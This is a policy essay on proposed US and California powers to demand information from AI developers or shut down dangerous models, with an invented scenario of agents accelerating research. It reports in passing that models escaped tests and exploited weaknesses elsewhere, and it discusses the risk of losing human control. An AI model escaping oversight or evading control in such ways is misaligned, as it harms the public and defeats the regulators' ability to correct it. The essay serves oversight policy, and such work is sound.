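On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in a "kill switch" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) attributed the change to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

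Under California's proposal, officials could order a shutdown if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

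None of these proposals is law. Newsom said on 23 November that he had a bill ready and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January if the work is unfinished (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

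In Congress, Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July and spent November trying to get it passed before the end of the year. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast found a large gap in the bill, which covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model.

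The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before release and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the NSA's review would last 30 days and could be extended by 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations but could go ahead with the release if the agency missed its deadline.

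A third House bill, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline, and its sponsors are still asking for comments on the text. It would provide "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft has the narrowest power to stop a model. A biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts points out that no reported incident has done this much harm, but the test concerns a foreseeable risk, so officials wouldn't have to wait for the damage. Anthropic has an interest in involving a judge,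 because in June the department took the company's newest models out of service without one.

The proposals combine information and control in different ways.

| Proposal | What officials would learn | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | Incidents within 48 hours; computing used to automate research; auditors' unredacted findings | A dangerous model, at once |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered incidents within 15 days | A system that a company offers to others |
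| American AI Security Act | The model, its training, tests and deployment plans | A release, until the developer follows the NSA's advice |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Safety frameworks and incidents | A model that poses a serious and immediate danger |
| Anthropic's draft | Test reports, incidents and evaluators' warnings | A release or use, with a judge's order |

In all five, the published descriptions of emergency action are about stopping a model, while the information comes from scheduled reports, reviews and outside evaluators. A California official who needs compelling evidence of a threat within hours may therefore have no quick way to get it.

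A separate emergency power to demand information would help, and it could have a lower threshold than a power to order a shutdown. A mistaken demand takes up some of a company's staff time and perhaps exposes some of its secrets, while a mistaken shutdown can cut off every customer, including hospitals or banks that rely on the model.

### What an emergency information power must settle

The law would first have to define the trigger. Bureau of AI criticises phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" for leaving unclear what evidence officials need. Before officials could demand information, a law could require either that two of the continuous signals pass levels set in advance or that an employee or evaluator give a credible warning. The centre could revise the levels every year.

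Making the emergency power depend on a declared national emergency would be a mistake. Only the president can declare one, as *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out when Senator Sanders declared one over AI around the start of December. A president who didn't want to alarm investors could leave the power unused by not declaring an emergency.

Who decides whether to use the emergency power matters nearly as much. The monitoring centre's director would understand the evidence best, while a cabinet secretary would answer to Congress for the decision. Requiring both to sign would make abuse harder, but each official would need a deputy who could sign at night.

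An emergency power should distinguish existing records from new work. Officials could reasonably ask for computing records, test scores and logs within 24 hours, and for the results of a new test within 48. They would rarely need the model's weights, which are the most dangerous thing to copy.

Confidentiality rules would have to cover how the government uses developers' answers as well as whether it publishes them. A complete ban on passing answers to other agencies would go too far, since it could protect a company that had committed a crime. A narrow version of the safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues proposed would still let officials investigate the same events by ordinary means.

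Court review should work differently for information demands than for shutdown orders. A judge can lift a mistaken shutdown order the next day, but can't make officials forget a trade secret they have read. So a law could make a shutdown order effective at once, as California proposes, but let a company withhold sensitive records for a few hours until a duty judge had heard its objection. This would also fit the constitutional rule that a company must be able to seek review before being punished for refusing.

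Reports to the legislature could follow the 48-hour rule in the Moran bill. Both individual demands and the power itself could expire. A demand might lapse after 30 days unless officials justified renewing it. The power could last five years, long enough to avoid the repeated renewal deadlines of the Defense Production Act but short enough to make Congress review how officials had used it.

### An illustration: the first three days of a research speed-up

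The company, figures and law in this example are invented. In it, Congress has passed a law creating an information power with the settings above, and an evaluator works inside a San Francisco developer. Time is counted from 9 a.m. on a Monday.

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator reads the company's weekly research report. The computing needed to reach a fixed test score has halved in three weeks, which normally takes six months. AI agents now use 60% of research computing, up from 20%. |
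| 1 | She calls the monitoring centre's duty officer. |
| 3 | Analysts look for dull explanations, such as new chips or an easier test. Daily computing figures confirm the shift to agents but don't explain the score. |
| 5 | The centre asks the company what has happened. Its lawyers promise an answer by Friday. |
| 8 | Two signals have passed their preset levels, so the centre's director and the commerce secretary sign a demand. |
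| 9 | The company receives it. By hour 33 it must produce 90 days of computing records, its internal test scores and the log of changes to its training code. By hour 57 it must run a secret test that the centre supplies. |
| 24 | The company hands over the records and scores but objects to releasing the log, which contains trade secrets. |
| 30 | A judge hears both sides by video. She lets two analysts read the log at the company's office without copying it. |
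| 46 | The analysts report that agents wrote 80% of the recent changes and that people reviewed only a tenth of those. They find no sign that an agent left the company's network. |
| 48 | The director briefs congressional leaders, 40 hours after signing the demand. |
| 57 | The secret test shows that the computing needed has fallen by a third, not by half. Some of the apparent gain came from familiar questions. |
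| 60 | The company agrees to restore human review and to reduce the agents' computing until it has done so. |
| 72 | The director tells the president that research has been running at about five times its normal speed. She recommends daily reports for the rest of the 30 days, and no shutdown. |

The first figures suggested that progress was nearly nine times faster, since 26 weeks of progress had taken three. But a fall of a third is only 0.58 of a halving, so a full halving would take about five weeks at that rate. Dividing 26 by five gives the director's figure of about five times faster. Without its own test, the centre would have alarmed the president with a figure almost double the director's.

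At five times the normal speed, the company could have made about 15 days' worth of ordinary progress during the three days. With 30 days to answer, as in the reporting rule proposed in 2024, it could have made 150 days' worth.

The unreviewed code is harder to judge. One official might see a careless company that had agreed to improve, while another might see a serious risk of losing human control, which is enough for a shutdown under California's proposal. Better information narrows this disagreement but doesn't settle it, so someone still has to decide how much unreviewed AI work is too much.

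Without the evaluator, the first event in the table might never have happened. No incident report was due because no model had escaped, and a pre-release review wouldn't have started because the company wasn't about to release anything. Officials might have learned of the change from the next quarterly summary or from a worried employee.

### Objections and replies

The executive could abuse the power by sending urgent demands to a company it disliked, or by leaking the answers. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the June order on early access rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary accountability. That is a reason for caution, but officials have shown that they can pressure developers without any new law. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a call for a more stable regulatory system after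 the action against Anthropic in June. A company could challenge a written demand in court, but that would restrain officials much less if they could use export controls instead, so Congress would need to limit this informal route as well.

An independent host might also help. *All Initiatives*, from California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, describes an earlier ballot proposal for a state commission that could investigate developers and issue emergency orders. Another House bill would create a board to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board would need a majority vote to open a case and could not punish anyone. Requiring a vote makes a board harder for one politician to misuse, but the board would struggle to meet an eight-hour timetable.

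A central store of developers' secrets would attract spies. The centre could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive records on company premises and keeping only its conclusions, and by deleting other records when the demand for them expired. Secrets aren't necessarily safer with the companies. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights from American developers. But the centre would need better security than any one company, because a thief who broke in could learn about several companies at once, including where each was weakest.

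A weak centre could also make things worse. If its staff couldn't interpret a log, a 24-hour demand would interrupt the company's engineers during a crisis and achieve nothing. Given CAISSI's present condition, this is the most important objection to answer before the power is created. Congress could prevent the emergency power from taking effect until the centre had a minimum number of qualified staff and had completed a drill with each developer.

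Developers might move abroad to avoid a duty to answer the government's questions. But Egan and colleagues estimate that 74.4% of the world's computing power is in the United States, and a company can't move a large data centre in a few months. The duty also burdens developers much less than a ban on releasing products would. It might still influence where they build their next data centres, particularly if American rules were much stricter than other countries'. The United States could apply the duty to any developer selling there, as the EU applies its rules to developers selling in its market.

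There is a reasonable case for waiting for more evidence, because early rules can rely on the wrong measure, as the computing thresholds of 2023 may have done. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for light rules that deal with core concerns, partly because President Trump could veto anything heavier.

The argument against waiting is that a government may lose the ability to act well. Hiring staff, writing tests and building secure rooms all take time, and a sudden speed-up in research would leave less of it. Egan and colleagues add that a disaster could set off a backlash like the one that held back nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. IFP similarly worries about hasty measures such as a ban on new data centres. Its test for acting early is that a policy should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger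 never arrives. An information power with a budget and an expiry date could meet that test fairly easily, but a standing power to stop models would be harder to justify on those terms.

The new Congress that meets in January will have at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill might need the support of 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress should still be the one to act, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, thinks the states have a duty to act if Congress doesn't.

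A state government can order a developer to report on a model or shut it down, but it can't easily give its officials the secret intelligence they might need to understand the report. A federal information power is therefore worth proposing separately from a shutdown power. Wiblin sees signs that compulsory incident reporting and kill switches could each win large majorities in both parties, though he is less sure of either than of tighter export controls.
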